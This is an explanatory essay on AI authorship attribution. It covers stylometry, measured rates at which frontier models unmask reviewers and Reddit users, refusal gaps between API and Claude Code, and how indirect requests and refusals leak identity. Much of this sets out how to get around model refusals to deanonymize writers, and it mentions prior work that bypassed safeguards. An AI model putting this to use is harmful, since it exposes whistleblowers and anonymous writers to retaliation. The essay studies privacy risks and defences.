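# Inferring authorship from language models that refuse to name an author

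## What authorship attribution is and what a refusal withholds

Authorship attribution is the task of deciding who wrote a text. Literary scholars and forensic linguists have long done this using statistics and samples of each candidate's writing. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt it from the text alone, but they sometimes decline. Suppose an employee of a small firm publishes an anonymous complaint about unpaid overtime, and a manager asks an assistant who wrote it. The assistant declines to name anyone but describes the style: the writer drops articles, uses British spelling and handles accounting terms with ease. The firm has twenty employees, and the manager reads their emails every day. The assistant has withheld the name, but how much it has withheld about the author depends on what the manager can do with the description.

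*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) describes a lawsuit by Machine Zone, a games company, against the unknown author of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. Glassdoor refused to identify the author, and an appellate court sided with the site. To test what the company might have learned from the writing itself, Wang used samples from 17 authors, about 6,500 words each, in place of the company's files. Wang held back one sample to serve as the anonymous review and trained a simple classifier on how often each author used function words (grammatical words such as "is" and "that"). The classifier ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a blind guess. This is only one illustration, and 0.18 would be weak evidence in court, but it may be enough for an employer who wants to know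 whom to watch.

Wang counts whistleblowers, activists and journalists among the people most at risk. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) add abuse survivors, pseudonymous forum users, and peer reviewers, who could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected.

The same skill has legitimate uses, so developers can't simply forbid all discussion of style. Scholars use it to settle who wrote disputed works. Forensic linguists examine questioned documents word by word for legal cases, though Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024), in *ALMs*, advise treating a program's answer as one clue among several. Investigators use it to find out whether one operator runs several propaganda accounts that seem independent. Business Standard described this last use in an article about research at Anthropic, ETH Zurich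 and the MATS programme on deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a person or to another account. The article also warned that the same technique could be used for harassment and surveillance.

### Candidates, pairs and open-world naming

Textbook attribution starts from a closed candidate set, a list of people that must include the true author, and picks one of them. If the true author is missing from the list, the method still picks someone, who didn't write the text. To avoid this, researchers have tried adding a "none of these" option or letting the program give no answer when its confidence is low.

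Authorship verification means deciding only whether two texts have the same author, so an investigator can test one suspect at a time without knowing all the others. Open-world naming means identifying a text's author from among all writers, with no list of candidates.

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, supplied the tools for the first two tasks. Wang lists the conditions it requires: a single author, several thousand words of reference writing from each candidate, usually at least several hundred words in the questioned text, a similar genre on both sides, and no heavy editing. Many anonymous posts fail at least one of these. Language models have loosened the conditions but not removed them. Claude Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, identified who wrote 13.8% of the short stories under 500 words that Desai and colleagues gave it, and 43.3% of those over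 4,000 words. Each group had only about thirty stories, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### From word counts to language models

The classic study concerns *The Federalist*, a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to 12 of them. Their styles were hard to tell apart. In a 1941 count, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's averaged 34.59.

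Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, turned to words that hardly anyone chooses deliberately. A word like "war" is a bad guide, since its frequency follows the topic. "Upon" is a very good one: Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should therefore contain around six, and most of Madison's should contain none. Mosteller and Wallace combined many such words in two ways. In the main analysis they used Bayes' theorem to turn word counts into odds for one author over the other. In the simpler one they gave each word a weight $w_i$, multiplied it by the word's rate $x_i$ in an essay, and added up the results:

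$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Mosteller and Wallace chose the words and weights using about half of the essays of known authorship and tested the score on the rest, because words chosen to separate two authors in one batch tend to separate them less well in the next. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays, and published the full study as *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964). Their problem was easier in one respect, because there were only two candidates and both had left plenty of signed prose.

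Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, handles longer lists. Desai and colleagues used a version of it to compare the styles of AI models, and their procedure shows how it works. They measured the relative frequency of the 150 most common words, plus 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They converted each measurement to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average over all texts. Then they averaged each writer's z-scores and took the mean absolute difference between two writers $A$ and $B$ over the $n$ features:

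$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar z_i(A) - \bar z_i(B)\right|$$

A distance of zero means identical, but in practice no writer scores zero even against themselves. When Desai and colleagues split one writer's texts into random halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart, so a distance near 0.2 between two writers is roughly the smallest the measure can show.

Counting common words throws away the rare ones, and a rare word can be telling. Huang and colleagues give the example of "baseball". In an article about the sport it says next to nothing about the author, while as a metaphor in an article about something else it may say a lot. Their method trains a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the known writing of each candidate. It then computes the perplexity of the questioned text under each copy, a measure of how badly the copy predicts it. For a model $M$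 and a text $T$ of $t$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1,\dots,x_t$,

$$\mathrm{ppl}(M,T) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_M(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

and the candidate whose copy has the lowest perplexity wins. With 50 candidates, this picked the right blogger 83.6% of the time and the right news writer 74.9% of the time. A much older kind of method, which counts short sequences, got 76.7% on the news articles, so the gain was uneven. Huang and colleagues also concede that recurring topics may have flattered the scores.

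All of these methods need a list of candidate authors and samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave models neither, and no web access. Fable 5.2 still named the reviewer for 55.4% of 15,136 reviews, which 3,342 people had written for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. The model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Open-world naming had been hopeless for decades, but it is now possible for some writers.

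### Indirect requests and the evidence behind the answers

A direct request is for the author's name, while an indirect request is for something less than a name that still carries information about the author. The answer to an indirect request is a component judgement, of which there are four main kinds.

- A style description sets out the habits visible in a text, such as spelling, punctuation, sentence rhythm or signs of a second language.
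- A similarity judgement takes a pair of texts and estimates how alike their styles are, or whether one person wrote both. It is verification under another name when the model answers the second question.
- A ranking orders a list of possible authors that the user supplies, without necessarily putting a name to the text outright.
- A comparison with known samples sets the anonymous text beside writing whose authors the user already knows. It resembles what Mosteller and Wallace did, with a language model in place of the word counts.

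With only a short list of candidates, a model can identify an author much more often than people can. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether a reviewer's few hunches about who wrote a paper would be enough to identify the author. Models ranked the right candidate first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

All four kinds of answer can draw on the text the user supplies and on parametric knowledge, which is what a model has retained from training.

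Open-world naming depends heavily on parametric knowledge. Desai and colleagues gave models only a writer's name and had them rate their familiarity with the writer from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon then named the right author for between 1.3% and 4.2% of texts by writers they had rated 0, and for about 58% to 61% of texts by those they had rated 3. The models had learned about the writers from other work and can't simply have memorised the answers, since the texts were either private or, for the most part, newer than the models.

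Comparison with known samples doesn't require prior information about the candidate authors. Wang's classifier started with none about its 17 authors. Open-world naming is therefore very unlikely to identify a person who has never published, but someone who has that person's emails may still be able to. A well-known novelist can be named without anyone supplying samples.

Attribution often draws on both the text and outside knowledge. In one signed review from the journal *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view on whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling. These clues were all in the text, but getting from them to one name took knowledge of who works in the field. A model can have that knowledge, but so can a colleague, and the manager in the invented case has it.

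Any safeguard therefore has to deal with both what a model has learned about a writer and the samples a user supplies. If a developer erased everything a model had learned about one writer, the model could no longer name that writer from memory, but it could still compare a text with supplied samples much as before. A filter that blocked pasted samples would prevent that comparison but still let the model name writers from memory. A rule that only keeps names out of replies removes neither source of evidence.

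### Refusals, blocks and abstentions

A reply can lack a name for different reasons, and studies that combine them are hard to interpret. In a refusal, the model replies that it will not do the task. In a provider block, the company's filter stops the exchange, whatever the model would have written. In an abstention, the model attempts the task but names no one, usually because it finds too little evidence.

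An abstention is much more informative than a refusal about whether the model could have named the author. When Desai and colleagues queried Fable 5.2 through the programming interface (API), most of its replies without a name were abstentions, and they clustered on writers the model had reported little familiarity with. But the model sometimes refused when it plainly could have answered. It gave no answer on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and on only 14 through the API. In a closer comparison with the same texts and prompts, many replies became refusals through Claude Code even for familiar writers, although the model had the knowledge to answer on both routes.

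This is what one should expect from refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Capability removal would leave the model unable to do the task at all. The two can look the same from outside when a request is direct, but they differ on indirect requests, because a model with refusal training can still read a text closely and still has whatever it learned about the author. Writers cannot undo that learning themselves, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, deleting posts does not remove them from the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of existing systems.

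Removal would probably also weaken other abilities. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users given only a username and a forum name, and then attribute its own imitations. It recognised the target in at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. Because the model judged its own imitations, this is weak evidence that they would fool a human reader, but it does suggest that naming an author and writing like one depend on much the same knowledge.

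### Precision and recall

"Accuracy" can mean precision or recall, and the difference matters here. Precision is the share of the names a model gives that are correct. Recall is the share of all authors sought that the model names correctly. A model that names an author only when it is sure can have high precision and low recall.

This example uses the figures that Desai and colleagues report for recent public texts. It assumes 1,000 such texts and, for simplicity, that every reply names somebody. The models also state their confidence, so a user can ignore any answer below 25%.

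| Answers the user keeps | Authors named | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, all | 1,000 | 270 | 27% | 27% |
| Fable 5.2, confidence of 25% or more | 250 | 217 | 87% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, confidence of 25% or more | 720 | 53 | 7% | 5% |

Discarding Fable 5.2's low-confidence answers removes 697 wrong names and 53 correct ones. The same confidence threshold barely helps with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model whose answers are mostly high-confidence but rarely correct.

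Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the user's goal. Someone who searches thousands of posts for anyone to expose can tolerate low recall as long as precision is high. A company looking for a particular whistleblower needs that person's text to be among the hits. In the middle row, 33 of the 250 names belong to people who did not write the text, and some of them may be blamed for it.

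## How often deployed models refuse to name an author

An indirect request gets around a refusal only if the model refuses the direct request. In tests on 18,677 texts, Desai and colleagues asked several leading models directly to name the author, and the models nearly always attempted an answer. Each request contained one text, so the models had only that text and their parametric knowledge to use.

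### Six collections of texts

Two of the six collections were private. The larger holds the 15,136 reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One researcher, who had been a programme chair of that conference, ran these experiments alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The smaller holds 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files.

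The other four collections consist of public writing that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. They contain 1,559 reviews from journals that publish their peer reviews, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues removed names, bylines, acknowledgements and links to personal pages before sending anything to a model. They left in citations of the writer's own work, which reveal who some reviewers are. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews that contained such a citation, and for 17% of the rest.

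The table gives the percentage of texts whose author each model named correctly, excluding texts for which the model refused to name an author. GPT-6.1 Sol is a model from OpenAI.

| Collection | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
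| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Scoring was more generous in some rows than in others. A paper counted as solved if the model named any one of its authors. For the ICML reviews, a name still counted if the middle name was missing or the first name was abbreviated. Strict matching would lower Fable 5.2's score from 55.4% to 50.1%. On Reddit, only the exact username counted.

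The models scored low on journal reviews because many of the reviews appear to be AI-written. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Excluding them raises Fable 5.2's score to 39.3%. On the 90 reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent, Fable 5.2 scored 78%.

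The contributed private reviews come from only six people, so the 56% figure describes those six better than it describes reviewers in general. The Reddit average combines forums with very different rates. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the C++ programming language and 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums when they collect training data. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the companies don't publish the data.

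Asking again made little difference. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%, so the result varied between runs for only about 12%. Using a newer model had a much larger effect. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named nearly twice as many Reddit accounts.

### Who the models can name

These averages combine people whom a model names almost every time with people whom it almost never names. Identification rates varied as sharply with familiarity among the ICML reviewers as among other writers. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3 for familiarity, and for none of the reviews by people it had rated 0.

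Fable 5.2 also named authors more often when they had more public activity. On Reddit, it named the author of 2% of comments from accounts that had posted nothing in the same forum over a twelve-month period, 13% from accounts with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% from accounts with more than 500. For fiction, Desai and colleagues used the number of ratings on Goodreads, a book review site. The model named the author of 4% of stories by people without a Goodreads profile and all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

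The model's own familiarity rating was a better predictor of identification than any of these public measures. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time (counting ties as half), but more posts only 78% of the time. For ICML reviewers, the number of papers and the number of citations were both poor predictors, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.11.

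A low rating doesn't make anyone safe, though. Gemini 4 Argon named the right Reddit account 126 times, and in 70 of those cases it had rated the account below the midpoint of the scale. It was much less likely to name any given low-rated account, but there were so many of them that they supplied more than half of the correct answers. A model may still be able to name someone after answering that it hasn't heard of them.

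Many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and raising it also widens the group at risk. At the lowest setting, Fable 5.2 named the writer of about 8% of comments from accounts it had rated a little familiar, and at the highest, about 38%. There were only about 19 such accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The setting hardly mattered for very familiar accounts, since the model already named the writer of about 88% of their comments at the lowest setting.

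### How much to trust a confident answer

On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 17.5% and an accuracy of 27.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average stated confidence of 42.8% and an accuracy of 5.4%.

Someone trying to expose a writer needs to know how often a model's confident answers are right. When the models stated a confidence of at least 25%, 87% of Fable 5.2's names were correct, compared with 76% for Opus 5.5 and slightly over half for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of at least 80% in only 0.3% of its answers, or about ten of 3,100 texts, compared with 3.3% for Argon.

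So a user of the best model can mostly tell which names to believe, and a user of a weaker one can't.

### Refusals, blocks and missing names

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 declined to name an author more often than the other models, but refusals and provider blocks together affected fewer than 2% of the documents they were given through the API.

Anthropic's filter blocked 24 requests to Fable 5.2, 20 of them about journal reviews. The filter may have reacted to the subject of a review, such as a dangerous pathogen, rather than to the question about its author. The model itself refused in writing only 11 times, all on Reddit comments. It abstained on another 151 texts, mostly because it found too little evidence. Privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person came up in 50 of these 162 refusals and abstentions.

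Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 named nobody on 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 on 6.0%, counting blocks, refusals and abstentions together. These percentages can't refer to all 18,677 texts, because Fable 5.2's 186 missing names would be only 1% of them. They fit the roughly 3,100 recent public texts better, though not exactly. It is therefore unclear how often the models declined to name ICML reviewers, whose texts make up by far the largest collection.

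The low refusal rate may also depend on which texts the models saw. The Reddit comments came from 32 forums, mostly about programming, science and other scholarly subjects, and Desai and colleagues had filtered out comments with sensitive disclosures. The filtering was considerate, but it means the study can't show how a model responds to, say, an abuse survivor's account of a former partner. A model might well refuse more often in such cases, where the writer usually has more to lose than someone discussing compilers or economics.

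### The gap between the API and Claude Code

Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 26% of the Reddit comments when it ran inside Claude Code, compared with about 1% through the API.

Desai and colleagues then ran a closer comparison on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments, sending the same texts by both routes. They deliberately included many writers whom Fable 5.2 had rated as familiar, so its scores are higher here than on a random sample. Opus 5.5 sorted the replies that named nobody. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined on grounds of privacy, ethics or policy, or without giving a reason, and put it in a separate group if the model replied that it could not identify the writer. With a plain question about the author, the results were:

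| Texts and route | Named someone | Named the right person | Refused | Could not identify | Blocked or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 | 0 |
| Reddit, API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 | 1 |
| Reviews, Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 205 | 218 | 13 |
| Reviews, API | 294 | 128 | 22 | 168 | 16 |

Fable 5.2 refused 89% of the requests about Reddit comments when used through Claude Code, which reduced the number of accounts it correctly exposed from 157 to 22. Refusal training can therefore greatly reduce how many accounts a model exposes in response to direct requests. Even through the API, the model refused 15% of the plain questions about Reddit comments, far more than the headline figure of under 2%. The wording of the request also affected the refusal rate, though less than the route did, and the headline figure reflects the wording the researchers used in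 their main experiment.

The gap between the routes remained when Desai and colleagues replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own, disabled its tools and removed the account holder's email address. The last column of the table hardly differs between the two routes, so the extra refusals came from the model's own replies and not from a stricter filter.

Other explanations are speculative and harder to test. Anthropic may apply different settings to Claude Code or add text that users cannot see. Or some trace of the coding tool may remain in the input, and Fable 5.2 may have learned in training to be more careful in that setting. Anthropic could settle the matter by comparing the complete input on the two routes, which outsiders can't do.

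The reasons Fable 5.2 gave for refusing don't establish why it refused, because a model's account of its own behaviour may not match what caused it. Of the 443 refusals about Reddit comments in Claude Code, 422 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person and only 6 mentioned privacy. For journal reviews, 113 of 205 mentioned wrongful naming and 78 mentioned the reviewer's anonymity. If the risk of naming the wrong person were the real cause, one would expect the model to refuse mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but in Claude Code it also refused for many writers it had rated as familiar.

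The stated reason for refusing still matters for safety. A safeguard against wrong names would mostly suppress low-confidence answers, since these are usually wrong. It would usefully protect innocent people from false accusations, but it would not protect a whistleblower whom the model names correctly with high confidence.

Desai and colleagues also left out chat apps such as ChatGPT, the products that most people use, because these can pass personal details to the model. In an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. Avoiding the apps was the right choice for measuring accuracy, but it means the study doesn't measure how often a model refuses when a manager pastes a complaint into an ordinary chat window. The study also doesn't compare routes for OpenAI's or Google's models.

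### Thirty-three interviews

An agent that can search the web can use more information than a model on its own. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. An AI interviewer had asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues chose the 33 transcripts in which scientists talked about their past research, condensed each into a profile, and had the agent search for the person.

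The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists. Lermen and colleagues judged 9 of these names correct, for a precision of 82% and a recall of 27%. They judged the other 2 wrong because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic records. In the remaining 22 cases the agent either refused or abstained for lack of evidence, and the published count doesn't separate the two. Safeguards could therefore have protected anywhere from none of the scientists to two-thirds of them.

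The test also measures something other than style recognition. If a scientist describes an unusual project, anyone can look it up, so the agent may be able to identify the scientist without using their writing style.

Lermen and colleagues mention that earlier work on the same interviews got past models' safeguards and identified 6 of 24 scientists. They estimate that their agent found 50% more matches. That is true of the counts, but they also tried more people, and the shares are almost equal at 27% and 25%. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the groups of scientists and the methods differed and there was no answer key. Human judges decided which matches were right, and a match can look convincing when two scientists have worked on similar projects. The similar shares therefore don't show that safeguards made no difference.

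### Reports from individual writers

Some of the evidence about chat apps comes from writers who tested the models on their own writing. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026), a journalist who has published online for her whole adult life, described giving unpublished drafts to Claude Opus 4.7 in April, shortly after its release. The model named her from 125 words of a draft column about a foreign television series. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT named her from the film review and the essay but guessed other writers for the rest.

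To rule out leaks, Piper used a private mode with memory off. She got the same result for the column when a friend ran the test on his computer and when she used the API. Her account barely mentions refusals. Claude was at first reluctant to identify the author of the essay, who appeared to be a student applying to college, but it eventually named her.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes similar tests by the columnist Megan McArdle, who gave Opus 4.7 shorter and shorter passages to see how little text it needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words of an old piece of unpublished prose and 1,132 words of the opening of a science fiction novel. It needed only 124 words from some passages of a eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed the most specific biographical details.

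Both women are well known, so their cases are a poor guide to other people's risk. Stevens (2026) describes a more worrying case in *Claude knows who you are*. He calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, and he reports that Claude claimed not to know who he was but reliably named him from his writing.

Mills reports the opposite in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*. He has blogged under his own name for more than ten years, but Claude could not identify him even from a complete published post that accidentally included his blog's title. Mills thinks the model recognises a kind of writing and then names the most famous person who writes that way. Piper is the best-known writer in her niche, so this guess is often right for her.

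Piper's tests on her friends support part of this. With permission, she gave Claude some messages that a close friend had written in a private chat channel. The friend had published very little, and the model failed to name her. Instead it named two other members of the channel, Piper and another close friend of the writer. Given more passages, it named other mutual friends. It also attributed a different friend's writing to yet another friend. Piper suspects that people pick up habits of style from their social circle.

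A wrong answer of this kind can put suspicion on someone who didn't write the text. It can also harm the author, because it may still lead an investigator to the author's circle of friends, where a few more questions would identify the author.

Mills's explanation accounts well for such errors, but not for the successes that Desai and colleagues measured. A model that kept guessing a few famous names could not have picked the right person for more than half of the ICML reviews, which thousands of people wrote. The Reddit results are also evidence against fame as the deciding factor, since the accounts that Fable 5.2 named most often belonged to heavy posters in specialist forums, whom few outsiders would know. Having written a lot in places where AI companies collect text seems to matter more. That would fit both Stevens and Mills, although nobody has checked how much of either man's writing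 the models saw.

There are other reasons to be careful with these reports. One of Piper's readers got different names when he first repeated her test, then noticed that the model was choosing from a list of favourite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Another reader wondered whether the training data included Piper's earlier requests for models to guess an author, which would make her an easy guess. On LessWrong, a discussion forum, a commenter under a post also called *Claude knows who you are* found that Claude could identify him from his custom instructions alone. Results also vary with the model version. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, got worse results from a different version than Opus 4.7 had given on the same small set of samples.

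Piper's anecdotes show that a commercial chat app has named the author of unpublished writing, in several genres, without an obvious leak. Anecdotes like these can't establish how often this happens, because people whose tests fail seldom write about them. Mills did write about his failed test, but one failure doesn't give a rate either. Anecdotes are even weaker evidence of how often models refuse, since someone who wants to know whether a model can name them will usually keep trying until it answers.

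### Developers' rules and the replies they produce

Neither the experiments nor the anecdotes compare the models' replies with the written rules of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they can't show whether a refusal follows a rule about identifying people from text or comes from more general training. The relevant documents are usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, and system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model before release.

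The replies are only weak evidence about whether Anthropic has a rule against naming authors. In the closer comparison of routes, Desai and colleagues recorded 1,244 refusals by Fable 5.2 across all conditions, and just 33 mentioned a policy. Anthropic may still have such a rule, because training can teach a model to follow a rule without mentioning it. But users who are refused will seldom learn what the rule is, or whether it also covers style descriptions or rankings.

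System cards may contain relevant tests. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Claude knows who you are* recalls that the card for Opus 4.6 describes the model recognising a native Russian speaker from six unremarkable words of English. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, Anthropic had already documented an inference that would narrow the list of suspects in many workplaces without naming anyone.

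Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. They argue that developers could make models refuse more often, and cite Claude Code as proof.

### How far the premise holds

Deployed models refuse to name an author in some products and for some requests, but in many other cases they answer. Refusals were most common with Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, which usually refused when asked plainly who wrote a Reddit comment. Through the API the same model usually answered, and the other models refused even less often than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. There is no measured refusal rate for the popular chat apps, only reports from people who mostly got an answer.

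For writers with a large public record, a direct request often works, so an indirect one is unnecessary. Indirect requests matter more for people whom the model can't name from memory, such as an employee who has never published anything. They would also matter more if developers followed the advice of Desai and colleagues and trained their models to refuse direct requests everywhere.

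## Why permitted answers can reveal a withheld one

Statisticians had to deal with indirect requests decades before language models existed. A census office publishes totals for groups of people and promises to keep each person's record secret, but a reader who combines enough totals can sometimes work out a single record. Computer scientists call the methods for preventing this "inference controls". *Data Security* (Denning and Denning) distinguishes them from access controls, which regulate who may read which data. Access controls are little help here because the user asks only permitted questions. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) points out that they also keep no history of what a user has already learned. A language model that declines only direct requests to name an author has much the same weakness.

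### Recovering a refused figure by subtraction

Denning and Schlorer give a simple example in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. An electrical engineering department has one female professor. If it publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men, anyone can subtract the second from the first to find her salary.

Refusing questions about very small groups almost always fails to keep individual data secret, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979). In their invented example, a program answers questions about a database of 12 university employees. It gives the count or total for any group a user describes, but refuses if the group has fewer than two people or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, a user could subtract the total for 11 people from the total for all 12.) Suppose a user wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor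 of computer science. The program refuses to give a total for female computer science professors because Dodd is the only one. But it does give the total salary for all five women, $90,000, and for the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

That calculation requires knowing what sets Dodd apart. Denning and colleagues also found a general version that requires no knowledge of anyone in the database. Let $n$ be the number of records and $k$ the size of the smallest group the program will answer about. Choose any group $T$ with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members, and let $\bar T$ be everyone else. If $q$ stands for the total over a group, then for any group $C$ that is too small,

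$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar T) - \left[q(T) + q(\bar T)\right]$$

The program will answer all four questions on the right, because each concerns a group of permitted size. The first two totals together count the members of $C$ twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for the whole database leaves the total for $C$. With the seven men as $T$, this gives 119 + 90 − 194 = 15 thousand dollars, which is Dodd's salary again. The same $T$ works for every group that is too small, and a similar formula handles groups that are too large.

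A suitable $T$ always exists if the database has at least $4k$ records and they fall into at least $2k+1$ distinguishable classes. Stricter limits don't help much, because a variant with two groups still works when $k$ is as large as a third of the database, and by then the program refuses too many questions to be of much use to statisticians. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep individual records completely secret while giving exact answers about arbitrary groups.

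If the user knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department, the simpler method still reveals that one of the two women there earns $15,000, but not which one. Denning and colleagues also count ruling something out as a disclosure, such as learning that Dodd doesn't earn $25,000. Similarly, an answer that reliably ruled out 17 of the invented firm's 20 employees as the author would leave the manager with only three to question.

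The analogy with language models is imperfect because a style description is inexact and subtraction can't turn it into a name. A closer precedent is the linkage attack, in which someone matches records without names to records with names. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes how a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by comparing supposedly anonymous hospital data with the public voter register. Many people share a postcode, a date of birth or a sex, but the combination of all three can be enough to identify one person. Habits of style may combine in the same way. How far they narrow the search depends on how common each habit is and whether the same people tend to have several of them.

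### Refusals that disclose something

In query auditing, a program keeps a history of a user's questions and refuses any whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret. Dwork and Roth raise two objections. A refusal can itself disclose something, and checking every combination can be infeasible. For a rich enough query language, there may be no procedure that can decide whether two questions together isolate one person. Plain English is at least as hard to check, which limits what developers can expect from monitoring across requests.

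*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, illustrates this with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses to answer. If the largest were 7, the auditor could have answered safely, because the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. An answer would give away a number only if the largest were 5, since all three would then have to be 5. The refusal therefore reveals all three numbers.

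*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) introduced the standard remedy. Its auditor decides whether to refuse by looking at the questions and the answers already given, but not at the true answer to the new question. The user could run the same test and predict the refusal, so the refusal gives them no new information. However, this auditor refuses more often. Once it has given out the sum of 15, it must refuse to give the largest number, whatever that is, because all three numbers could be 5. The 2013 journal version is titled *Denials leak information*. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor with the same aim for a mix of questions about sums, maximums and other statistics.

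The same thing could happen with a language model that refuses when it recognises the writer and otherwise replies that it can't tell. Each refusal would then reveal that the writer has a public record. If only two of the firm's twenty employees have ever published anything, the manager has two suspects. If the model refused every such request, its refusals would reveal nothing about the writer.

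Fable 5.2 came fairly close to this on Reddit comments in Claude Code, where it refused most plain requests. Through the API, its abstentions clustered on unfamiliar writers, so an abstention there is weak evidence that the author isn't widely published. A manager could still combine that evidence with other clues.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine uncertain clues. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let $A$ be the claim that a certain person wrote the text, and let $E$ be a piece of evidence, such as a model's judgement. Then

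$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account. On the right are the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if this person wrote the text divided by its probability if someone else did. A ratio above 1 is evidence that this person wrote the text, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

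The word "upon" in *The Federalist* is a real example. If each man's uses were scattered at random at the rates Mosteller and Wallace found, the probability that a 2,000-word essay contained no "upon" would be about 0.0025 for Hamilton and about 0.72 for Madison. The word's absence would therefore favour Madison by a likelihood ratio of about 290. In practice uses of a word tend to cluster, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

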